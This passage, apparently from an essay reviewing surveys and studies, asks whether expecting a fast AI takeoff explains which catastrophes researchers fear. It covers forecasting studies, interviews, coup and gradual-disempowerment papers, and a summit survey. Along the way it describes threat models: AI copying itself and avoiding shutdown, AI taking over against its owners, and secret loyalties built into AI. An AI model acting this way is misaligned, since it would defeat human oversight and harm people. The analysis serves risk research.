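
Familiarity could affect which risks people name as well as how worried they are. It is easy to imagine a dictator using AI for surveillance, but misaligned takeover takes more explaining. Someone who has never encountered the idea of instrumental convergence may not see why an AI would seek power at all. The books and essays that explain this often also argue for a fast takeoff, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does.

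Suppose 50 of 100 researchers have read this literature. Of these readers, 60% expect a fast takeoff and 60% put misalignment first. Only 20% of the others hold each view, and the two beliefs are unrelated within each group. Then 40 people expect a fast takeoff, and 20 of them (50%) put misalignment first. Of the 60 who don't expect one, 20 (33%) put misalignment first. A survey of all 100 would show the link that the common explanation predicts, although nobody's view of takeoff had any effect on their priorities.

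This is a bigger problem for surveys of machine-learning authors than for surveys of the safety field, where nearly everyone knows the basic ideas. But even safety researchers' views might depend on what they read first. A researcher who learned the subject from Bostrom started with a scenario in which one system takes off suddenly, while one who learned it from Christiano started with many systems and a gradual loss of control. To rule this out, a survey would have to ask which arguments people encountered first, not just whether they recognise the terms.

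### Eighty hours with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Alexander's suspicion in a second study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The study brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

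For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

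So a lack of exposure to the arguments doesn't explain these sceptics' views. But they were an unusual group, because the institute chose people who had taken part in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded. The study shows that well-informed people can remain sceptical, but it doesn't show that Field's respondents would have remained sceptical if they had been as well informed.

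### The best question closed 5% of the gap

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four, estimating both how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. For any two people, the gap that should remain once the answer is known is then roughly

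expected gap = chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no

(Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version, which gives more weight to small changes near zero.)

The question expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a worried participant called Yael, for example, started 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found those abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. The pair's combined estimate of the chance that testers would find them was 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. On the study's own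 measure, this is a reduction of about 5%.

### Questions about fast change

None of the questions was explicitly about takeoff speed, but three were closely related to it. The table gives each group's median answers. The last column shows how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap for the median of the 121 possible pairs.

| Event | Chance it happens: worried / sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: worried / sceptics | Gap narrows by |
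|---|---|---|---|
| Within a single month before 2030, the computing power needed for a leading result in a major area of AI falls 100-fold | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 1.4% |
| By 2030 an AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | −5.3% (it widens) |

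The two sides disagreed about speed. The worried group thought each event at least five times as likely as the sceptics did, and on economic growth the sceptics' highest estimate (11.2%) was below the worried group's lowest (15%).

However, the sceptics remained far less worried than the others even when they assumed that change would be fast. When asked to imagine a 100-fold gain in efficiency within a month, which participants tended to read as a sign that AI was improving itself, the median sceptic tripled their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to only 0.3%. The median worried participant said 32%, about a hundred times as much. These were ten-minute forecasts about an event well short of a full takeoff, so they can't settle the matter, but they suggest that most of the gap comes from something other than expectations about speed, such as disagreement over whether AI would want to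 kill anyone or be able to.

Across all 22 people, the chance they gave to growth above 15% had a correlation of 0.72 with the chance they gave to catastrophe. This is weak evidence that beliefs about takeoff speed explain the disagreement over risk, because the organisers had recruited two groups from opposite ends of the range on catastrophe. In a sample like that, any belief on which the groups differ will correlate strongly with their estimates of risk, whether or not it has anything to do with why they disagree. The growth question is also an imprecise measure of takeoff speed. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, so someone who expects such growth could expect either Christiano's slow takeoff or a much faster one.

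Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the chance of a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. "Vincent", from the worried group, raised the probability to 60%, reasoning that AI that can transform an economy has much in common with AI that can end the world. "Stella", from the same group, lowered it to 1%. The question counted only output under human control, so Stella took such growth as a sign that people had learned to manage very powerful machines.

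Speed looks more important over longer periods. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought severe harm from AI would come later. They gave a 30% chance to extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, close to the worried group's 40%, but placed most of that risk after 2100.

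Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain as one of the main sources of disagreement. Much of the sceptics' reasoning concerned how slowly AI would affect the world. They mentioned clumsy robots, a long tail of jobs that still need people, and firms and governments that might hold back a working system. Someone could accept all of that and still expect AI itself to improve very quickly.

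Stella argued most directly for a link between takeoff speed and risk when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. If progress is smooth, a misaligned AI will be surrounded by others nearly as capable, many with their own reasons to stop it from hacking into military computers, so a catastrophe might not happen by default. In this argument, slow takeoff makes misaligned AI less dangerous but doesn't make war or misuse more dangerous.

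A broader study, *Why They Disagree* (2025), classified the sources of disagreement about extinction from AI. About 40% were differences in causal models (beliefs about what causes what), 26% were differences in forecasts, and only 4% were about definitions. Takeoff speed could fall under either of the first two, because it involves both forecasts, such as that AI will improve itself within months, and causal beliefs, such as that AI that does research speeds up research.

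### Which catastrophe each side expected

At one participant's suggestion, everyone in the paired study was also asked about a range of outcomes by 2100. These questions bear more directly than the rest of the study on which risks people prioritise.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
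| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humanity survives, but life is very bad, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| The same, but without humans intending it | 1% | 2.5% |

The worried group thought AI was 24 times as likely to cause extinction on its own initiative as people were to cause it by misusing AI. The sceptics thought misuse was slightly more likely. They also expected much slower change, which fits the common explanation, and the same people answered questions about both the speed of change and the source of the risk.

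However, the sceptics thought extinction through misuse was only about a seventeenth as likely as the worried group did. They ranked misuse first only because they thought extinction caused by AI acting alone was even less likely. The opening section's example about conditional probabilities shows the same effect.

In the last two rows, unlike the others, the sceptics' estimates really are higher. Their median for misery caused by misuse, such as a worldwide surveillance state, was twice the worried group's. But they also gave a higher figure to unintended misery, a category that included misaligned AI. They seem to have expected humanity to survive in more cases, which leaves more futures in which life could go badly.

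It is also impossible to attribute these differences to beliefs about speed in particular, because the two groups differed on nearly everything, including whether machines will develop dangerous goals and how far to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. A fairer test would look for the link within each group, among people who are about equally worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains each participant's forecasts on the candidate cruxes under an alias, so anyone could check whether the worried participants who expected rapid gains in efficiency also gave the highest estimates of catastrophe. Finding out which catastrophe they feared would require matching those forecasts with the same people's answers on outcomes. Each group would have at most eleven people, and fewer for some questions, because not everyone made all the ten-minute forecasts.

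The worried group's forecasts also show how hard it is to infer people's fears from what they want to prevent. Besides the growth question, one of the most informative questions for this group was whether major powers would go to war by 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 40% if war broke out and 19% if it didn't. A member of this group could sensibly spend a career preventing war because they fear an AI catastrophe.

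### Seventeen conversations

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews mostly covered which catastrophe to expect. The interviewer asked how a catastrophe would most likely happen, and discussed the speed of the transition with some of them.

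Seven interviewees accepted the story of takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought a "hard takeoff", lasting from hours to months, was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Only two discussed whether a single AI or many would end up in control, and both expected a single one. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and could not get anyone from MIRI, so these numbers don't show how common each view was in the field. Interviewees not counted as holding a view may never have been asked about it.

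David Krueger, a co-author of *ARCHES*, doesn't fit neatly into the common explanation. He found it highly plausible that less than a month would separate a more or less normal society from one with superhuman AI running amok, which is a fast takeoff by almost anyone's standard. But he traced the danger first to humanity's failure to coordinate, which he compared to decades of inaction on climate change. In his account, this failure eventually produces something close to the classic out-of-control superintelligence. A questionnaire that made him choose between structural risk and misaligned takeover would miss part of his view.

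The people who doubted the takeover scenario mostly gave reasons unrelated to speed. Alex Turner pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean, whereas the old arguments had assumed an AI would take every request literally. He thought an AI might still take over, but on a human's orders, and gave North Korea as an example. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%, because people whose labour is worthless have no bargaining power. Belrose therefore favoured open-source AI to spread the technology more widely, and accepted that it would make misuse easier.

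Others described slower kinds of breakdown. Gillian Hadfield worried that banks and courts would come to depend on AI systems that nobody could trust to follow the rules, until people stopped trusting the institutions as well. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that gradually comes to run without humans, who would eventually be confined to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps Australia. Richard Ngo expected misalignment and misuse to become harder to tell apart, which would make it harder to say which one a person had been worried about.

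The write-up mostly reports how many people held each view separately, so it doesn't show how many of the four who expected a hard takeoff were also among the seven who expected a misaligned takeover. The full transcripts might show this, but only five of the 17 people gave a clear opinion on whether takeoff would be hard.

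## 2025 to 2026: a fast takeoff becomes a reason to fear human power grabs too

The common explanation is that people who expect a fast takeoff worry about misaligned AI taking over, while people who expect a slow one worry about what humans do with AI. Two arguments that appeared in 2025 complicate this. One is that a fast takeoff would also help a person or small group seize power. The other is that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeoff or power-seeking AI.

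### A coup with very few people

Someone staging a coup needs soldiers to act, police to stand aside and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves an AI that is far better than any human at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

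The last of these depends most on takeoff speed. If AI takes over the work of AI research, the first company to automate its research this way may get far ahead of its rivals, and it may run its best systems for months before anyone outside uses them. It would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could object or warn the public. Davidson came to study coups through his work on takeoff speeds. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, the host introduces him as someone who works on takeoff speeds and, more recently, on people who might use AI to stage a coup.

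This argument has the same first half as Bostrom's argument for misaligned takeover, since in both a fast takeoff gives one project a decisive lead. They differ over whom the AI then obeys. A simple model makes this clear:

chance of misaligned takeover = *w* × *m*

chance of human takeover = *w* × (1 − *m*) × *g*

Here *w* is the chance that one project gains a decisive lead, *m* is the chance that its AI then takes over against its owners' wishes, and *g* is the chance that owners with an obedient AI use it to seize power.

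Suppose Dana expects a fast takeoff and puts *w* at 60%, while Emil expects a slow one and puts it at 10%. Both put *m* at 50% and *g* at 40%. Dana then gives misaligned takeover a 30% chance and human takeover 12%, while Emil gives them 5% and 2%. Dana thinks each takeover is six times as likely as Emil does, but both think misaligned takeover is two and a half times as likely as human takeover, so their disagreement about speed changes how worried they are but not which takeover they put first.

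Which risk ranks higher depends on *m* and *g*. If Dana thought alignment was easier and put *m* at 20%, she would give misaligned takeover 12% and human takeover about 19%. Some of the old pattern could still hold, because a fast takeoff leaves less time to find faults and so may also raise *m*. The two dangers can also occur together. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons and authority while removing the humans who could have checked it, which gives a system with its own goals a good opportunity to take over.

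### Losing influence without a sudden jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

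If AI does most of the work, wages disappear and the government gets its revenue from AI companies instead of citizens. It then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to the public. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm or an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Fixing one part of the problem can also make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits to support everyone who has lost their job, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

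This could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough.

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and coups both start from the fact that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and both concern what happens when rulers no longer need it. In a coup someone exploits that change deliberately, while gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone doing so. A respondent who finds one argument convincing therefore has some reason to accept the other, whatever takeoff speed they expect.

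"Gradual" here describes the loss of human influence, and AI itself could still improve quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a forecast by Andrew Critch in which the gradual catastrophe comes fairly early. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and thought the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

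A fast takeoff could still make gradual disempowerment less likely, because the process takes years and a machine or a dictator might suddenly take over before it finishes. Someone who accepts every step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument could give gradual disempowerment a low probability because they expect a fast takeoff.

### What a survey should now find

Together, the two arguments predict different survey results from those the common explanation predicts.

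| Risk | Who should worry more, on the common explanation | Who should worry more, given the 2025 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | People who expect a fast takeoff | People who expect a fast takeoff |
| Human takeover using AI | People who expect a slow takeoff, if it counts as misuse | People who expect a fast takeoff |
| Gradual loss of influence | People who expect a slow takeoff | People who expect a slow takeoff, or neither group |

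Human takeover is the best test because the two predictions about it are opposite. Suppose belief in a fast takeoff correlates at 0.4 with fear of misaligned takeover, and nothing else connects this fear with fear of human takeover. The two fears should then correlate at −0.16 if belief in a fast takeoff makes people less afraid of human takeover (a correlation of −0.4), and at +0.16 if it makes them more afraid (+0.4).

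A survey that groups human takeover with other kinds of misuse could miss the link between expecting a fast takeoff and fearing both AI and human takeover. Suppose an analyst uses AI Impacts' scale of concern, from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme), and subtracts each person's average score for dictators and terrorists from their score for misaligned AI. Someone who expects a fast takeoff gives misaligned AI 3, dictators 3 and terrorists 1, which comes to 3 − 2 = +1. Someone else who expects a slow takeoff gives misaligned AI 2, dictators 1 and terrorists 1, which comes to 2 − 1 = +1. The analyst would find no difference between them, even though the first person is more worried about both kinds of takeover.

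### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, of 182 invited, about both an intelligence explosion and the risks they saw in it. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The results were published in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field had previously surveyed experts about why they disagree on AI risk, and Douglas and Krueger had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* with others.

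Seven of the 25 worked at "frontier" companies, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four others used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power or good data. At least 11 researchers (20 + 16 − 25) must therefore have expressed both this concern and some doubt about explosive growth, so a person evidently doesn't have to be confident of a very fast takeoff to worry about automating AI research.

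Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while several academics thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. A PhD student argued that language models could not come up with the rare ideas that change a whole field. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one researcher at a frontier company expected change to be gradual and observable.

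The interviewees had several explanations for the split. People at the companies said they had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion might seem "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics noted that companies need to impress investors. Researchers who already believe in an intelligence explosion may also leave universities for the companies, in which case the companies' culture would not have caused their beliefs.

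The most common concern, which came up in 18 interviews, was that automated AI research would amplify other AI risks. In 17, people feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt. Only six interviews included concern about concentrated power, and six included concern about people losing their jobs or relevance. (The study's abstract nonetheless lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns.)

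Field and colleagues don't count these harms separately for each group, so only individual remarks connect the harms with employers. A former frontier researcher had a worry close to Davidson's, a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future. A current frontier researcher said the worry about self-improving AI contains all the others. A professor talked about companies that would no longer need many researchers. Those with little concern about any of these risks were mostly academics.

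These numbers may undercount the people worried about concentrated power, because interviewees weren't asked to rate each harm on a list. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about how companies would use AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it to themselves. That is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup, but interviewees usually explained it by commercial advantage or scarce computing power, and expecting secrecy doesn't imply expecting a coup.

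Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who write about automated AI research are more likely than others to consider it important, so "20 of 25" in this non-random sample doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. One person developed the categories, and nobody checked whether a second person would sort the interviews the same way. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped classify the answers behind the study's charts.

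Interviews like these are better at showing which combinations of belief exist and why people hold them. If even one researcher fears that a runaway lead would give its owner permanent control, then the prospect of a fast takeoff doesn't make everyone think of rogue AI. But even a hundred such interviews would not show how common that view is if the interviewers chose people the same way.

### Twenty-two authors and three dangers

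The idea that a fast takeoff threatens the balance of power among humans now has support well beyond Forethought, Davidson's institute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) names this as one of three main dangers. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Davidson.

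They count it as an intelligence explosion if AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. They illustrate this with a calculation that starts when AI does all AI research. Better software then provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again. From historical data, Chan and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

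4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A company still six months ahead would have a lead worth five years of progress at today's pace.

The historical data are sparse, and for two of the three research areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Even someone who accepted the calculation might not know how to answer a survey about takeoff speed, because seventeen months is too long for a "fast" takeoff of days to months, but AI would be improving extremely quickly by the end.

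The first danger Chan and colleagues describe is that AI would improve faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject each patient. The second is that people would lose control of AI as they stop taking part in AI research and no longer understand AI systems well enough to correct them. The third is that an intelligence explosion would erode the checks on power within and between states and companies. A country might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

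This list links a fast takeoff to terrorism and war as well as both kinds of takeover. It resembles the view of the 18 interviewees who thought automated AI research would amplify other risks. If most researchers share that view, those who expect a fast takeoff could be more worried about every risk without ranking the risks differently from their colleagues.

Chan and colleagues also note effects that could reduce the dangers. AI could speed up safety research, and the spread of new capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Their paper is not a survey, so it contains neither a ranking of the three dangers nor any individual author's probabilities. Its authors are also an unusual group because they chose to sign a paper about the risks of an intelligence explosion, and some may have signed mainly because of one of the dangers.

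### November 2026: earlier dates, and perhaps a faster takeoff

On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

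The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

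Forecasters reacted quickly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario "AI 2027", predicts when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had previously given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

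Even Christiano, who had long defended slow takeoff, now expected very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Christiano had already feared misaligned AI when he expected a slower takeoff.

Many people remained sceptical, as Mowshowitz notes in the same post.

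Most of these forecasts are about timelines, while takeoff speed is the time between two milestones, such as human-level AI and vastly superhuman AI. Suppose a researcher expected the first in 2031 and the second in 2033. If she now says 2027 and 2029, her timelines are four years shorter, but she still expects a two-year takeoff. If she says 2031 for both, her timeline for human-level AI hasn't changed, but she now expects a much faster takeoff. A sceptic who gives only a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 might expect it to start later or doubt that it will happen at all, so that figure combines beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed.

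METR's estimate could reasonably change both beliefs. If progress stays twice as fast, every remaining stage takes half as long. A person who expected four years until human-level AI and a two-year takeoff would now expect two years and a one-year takeoff. If the speed-up itself keeps growing, the later stages shrink more than the earlier ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Two readers could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about takeoff because only one expects the acceleration to compound.

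The AI Futures Project's forecasts also give some information about takeoff. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Suppose one of them gives this a 50% chance and gives fully automated AI research, which must come first, a 70% chance by the same date. Then if AI research is automated before 2028, the implied chance that AI also beats top experts by then is 50/70, or about 71%. That forecaster must expect the two milestones to be months apart in most cases where AI research is automated in 2027. But AI that beats top experts may still be some way from the end of a takeoff.

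### Asking the same people again

The AI Futures Project's updates return to the same people, so a change in who answered can't explain shifts in their timelines, as it could in surveys that recruit new respondents each time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. The sharp change came after METR's report in November. The milestones differ a little between updates.

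Repeat surveys could do the same for beliefs about risk. Suppose researchers asked 100 people about takeoff speed and human takeover in August 2026 and again in January 2027. In January, 40 of them expect a faster takeoff than before, and their average concern about human takeover has risen from 2.0 to 2.6 on a four-point scale. Among the 60 whose takeoff beliefs haven't changed, it has risen from 2.0 to 2.2. The extra rise of 0.4 would suggest that the two beliefs move together. Because this method compares each person with their own earlier answers, fixed differences between, say, technical researchers and policy specialists can't alone explain the result.

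This would also avoid relying on people's memories, unlike the 2020 survey, which asked how respondents' views of the "Superintelligence" scenario had changed. Researchers can't recreate a missing baseline in 2027 by asking people what they believed before METR's report, because what people have read since will influence their answers.

Even a good repeat survey might not show that one belief caused the other. The same news can change both. For example, a report might lead a reader to expect faster progress and also show how much a single company can keep secret. People who have become alarmed may also be more willing to answer again. To find out why people's concerns changed, researchers would need to ask them whether they think the leading AI will obey its owners. Someone who became more optimistic about alignment could shift from fearing an AI takeover to fearing human power grabs without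 changing their mind about takeoff speed.

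## February 2026: 59 leaders say where effort should go

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees which risks should get more effort. The survey listed misaligned AI takeover and AI-enabled human takeover as separate options, instead of including human takeover in a general misuse category. It didn't ask about takeoff speed, but it did ask when AGI would arrive, and the organisers compared those answers with the same people's priorities. Among published results from people who work on AI risk, this comparison is the closest to a test of the common explanation.

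### The guests and the questions

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the summit for invited guests who work on existential risk, either directly or in supporting roles such as grantmaking. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes plans for an earlier edition with about 160 people. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. If the 2026 summit was about as large, the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers were a little over a third of the guests. The organisers call them leaders and key thinkers in the field. (Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the account of the results, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.)

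The organisers first asked respondents, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They then asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, with an optional follow-up for the 25% year. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so AGI would count once it could be built, even if few employers used it.

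The question about priorities was whether the community tackling existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources towards each of several risks and fields. Respondents answered on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Median 2033, middle half of answers 2031 to 2036 |
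| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 replies) | Median 2030 |
| Effort on AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Effort on "better futures" | +0.51 |
| Effort on misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

"Better futures" is work on making the long-term future very good, beyond making sure that humanity survives.

Forty-three of the 59 leaders wanted more or much more effort on human takeover. Most of this support was either mild or offset by some opposition. The average score of +0.78 gives a total of 46 points across 59 people, and the 43 supporters would have contributed 43 points if they had all answered "more" (+1). So if nobody wanted less effort, only three people can have answered "much more" (+2).

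The average for misaligned takeover corresponds to a total of about −8 points. For example, the total would be −8 if 20 people had said "more", 28 had said "less" and 11 had wanted no change. The organisers thought this negative average was perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience.

Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields, out of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth. Only 15% chose it, somewhat below the 21% or so that each sub-field would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

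This doesn't mean few respondents feared misaligned AI, since a person could fear it above everything else and still choose three sub-fields that involve no alignment research. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, and would have given it "much more". Another saw information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the ways to avoid a takeover.

### The split at 2032

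The organisers then divided respondents by the date by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Those who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more effort on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards less. The slightly negative average came almost entirely from the later group.

The published totals limit how large the two groups can be. The median date was 2033, so at most 29 of the 59 leaders gave 2032 or earlier. A quarter of the answers were 2031 or earlier, so the earlier group had at least about 15 members. The later group therefore had between 30 and about 44.

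The totals also limit what the two groups' averages can be. If the earlier group had 25 people and averaged +0.2, its scores would total +5. The other 34 people's scores would have to total −13 to bring the sum to −8, so they would average −0.38. The gap between the groups would then be a little more than half a step on the five-point scale.

If expecting AGI soon goes with expecting a fast takeoff, the common explanation predicts this pattern. But the organisers report how answers differed by timeline only for misaligned takeover, not for human takeover, so we can't tell whether people who expected AGI soon ranked the two risks differently from everyone else or just wanted more effort on both.

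Here are two possibilities that fit the published averages, with the same invented groups of 25 and 34.

| | Earlier AGI (25 people) | Later AGI (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | +0.20 | −0.38 |
| Human takeover, if both groups felt the same | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| Human takeover, if the earlier group wanted more | +1.16 | +0.50 |

If both groups rated human takeover the same, the earlier group put it 0.58 points ahead of misaligned takeover and the later group put it 1.16 points ahead. Timelines would then be associated with a real difference in relative priorities. In the other case, the leads are 0.96 and 0.88, which are almost the same. People who expected AGI soon would then be more alarmed in general, and we couldn't tell from the split over misaligned takeover which danger they put first.

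The risk estimates give the second possibility some support. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation between expected AGI year and risk estimate was weak (−0.25). AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 respondents even that could be partly chance.

That correlation concerns total risk, whatever the cause, so it can't show which scenario people had in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" covered. One excluded futures where human preferences still had a major influence. Another counted only futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. On either reading, a permanent world dictatorship might not count, because humans would still be in charge, even if almost none of them had a say. Someone who mainly feared human takeover could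 therefore have given a low estimate.

The cut-off also separates people with nearly identical forecasts, since 2032 falls in one group and 2033 in the other. All the 50% dates fell between 2027 and 2045, so even respondents with "longer" timelines mostly expected AGI sooner than the machine-learning authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Those authors' combined forecast was 2047, for a somewhat more demanding milestone.

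### An arrival date is not a speed

The split would be evidence about takeoff only if respondents' AGI dates indicate what they expected to happen after AGI arrived. The main AGI question asked only for an arrival date.

The optional question doesn't show how long respondents expect AI to take to get from one level to the next. Its median was 2030, three years before the median for the 50% question, but this gap reflects uncertainty about when a single event will happen.

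One respondent noticed how easily people confuse AGI timelines with takeoff speed, commenting that many arguments for "slower timelines (around takeoff, rather than AGI)" are about how long it takes to spread AI's capabilities through the economy and remove the obstacles to using them. These delays shouldn't affect the AGI date under the survey's definition, which concerns what is feasible. But a respondent who read the definition quickly might have answered 2038 because companies are slow to adopt new technology. That answer would partly reflect a belief in a slow takeoff, at least in the sense of AI's impact on the world.

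AGI as defined requires capable robots as well as capable software because, as one respondent pointed out, more than 10% of jobs need a human body or something like one. The respondent's examples were builders, barbers and restaurant servers. Another respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

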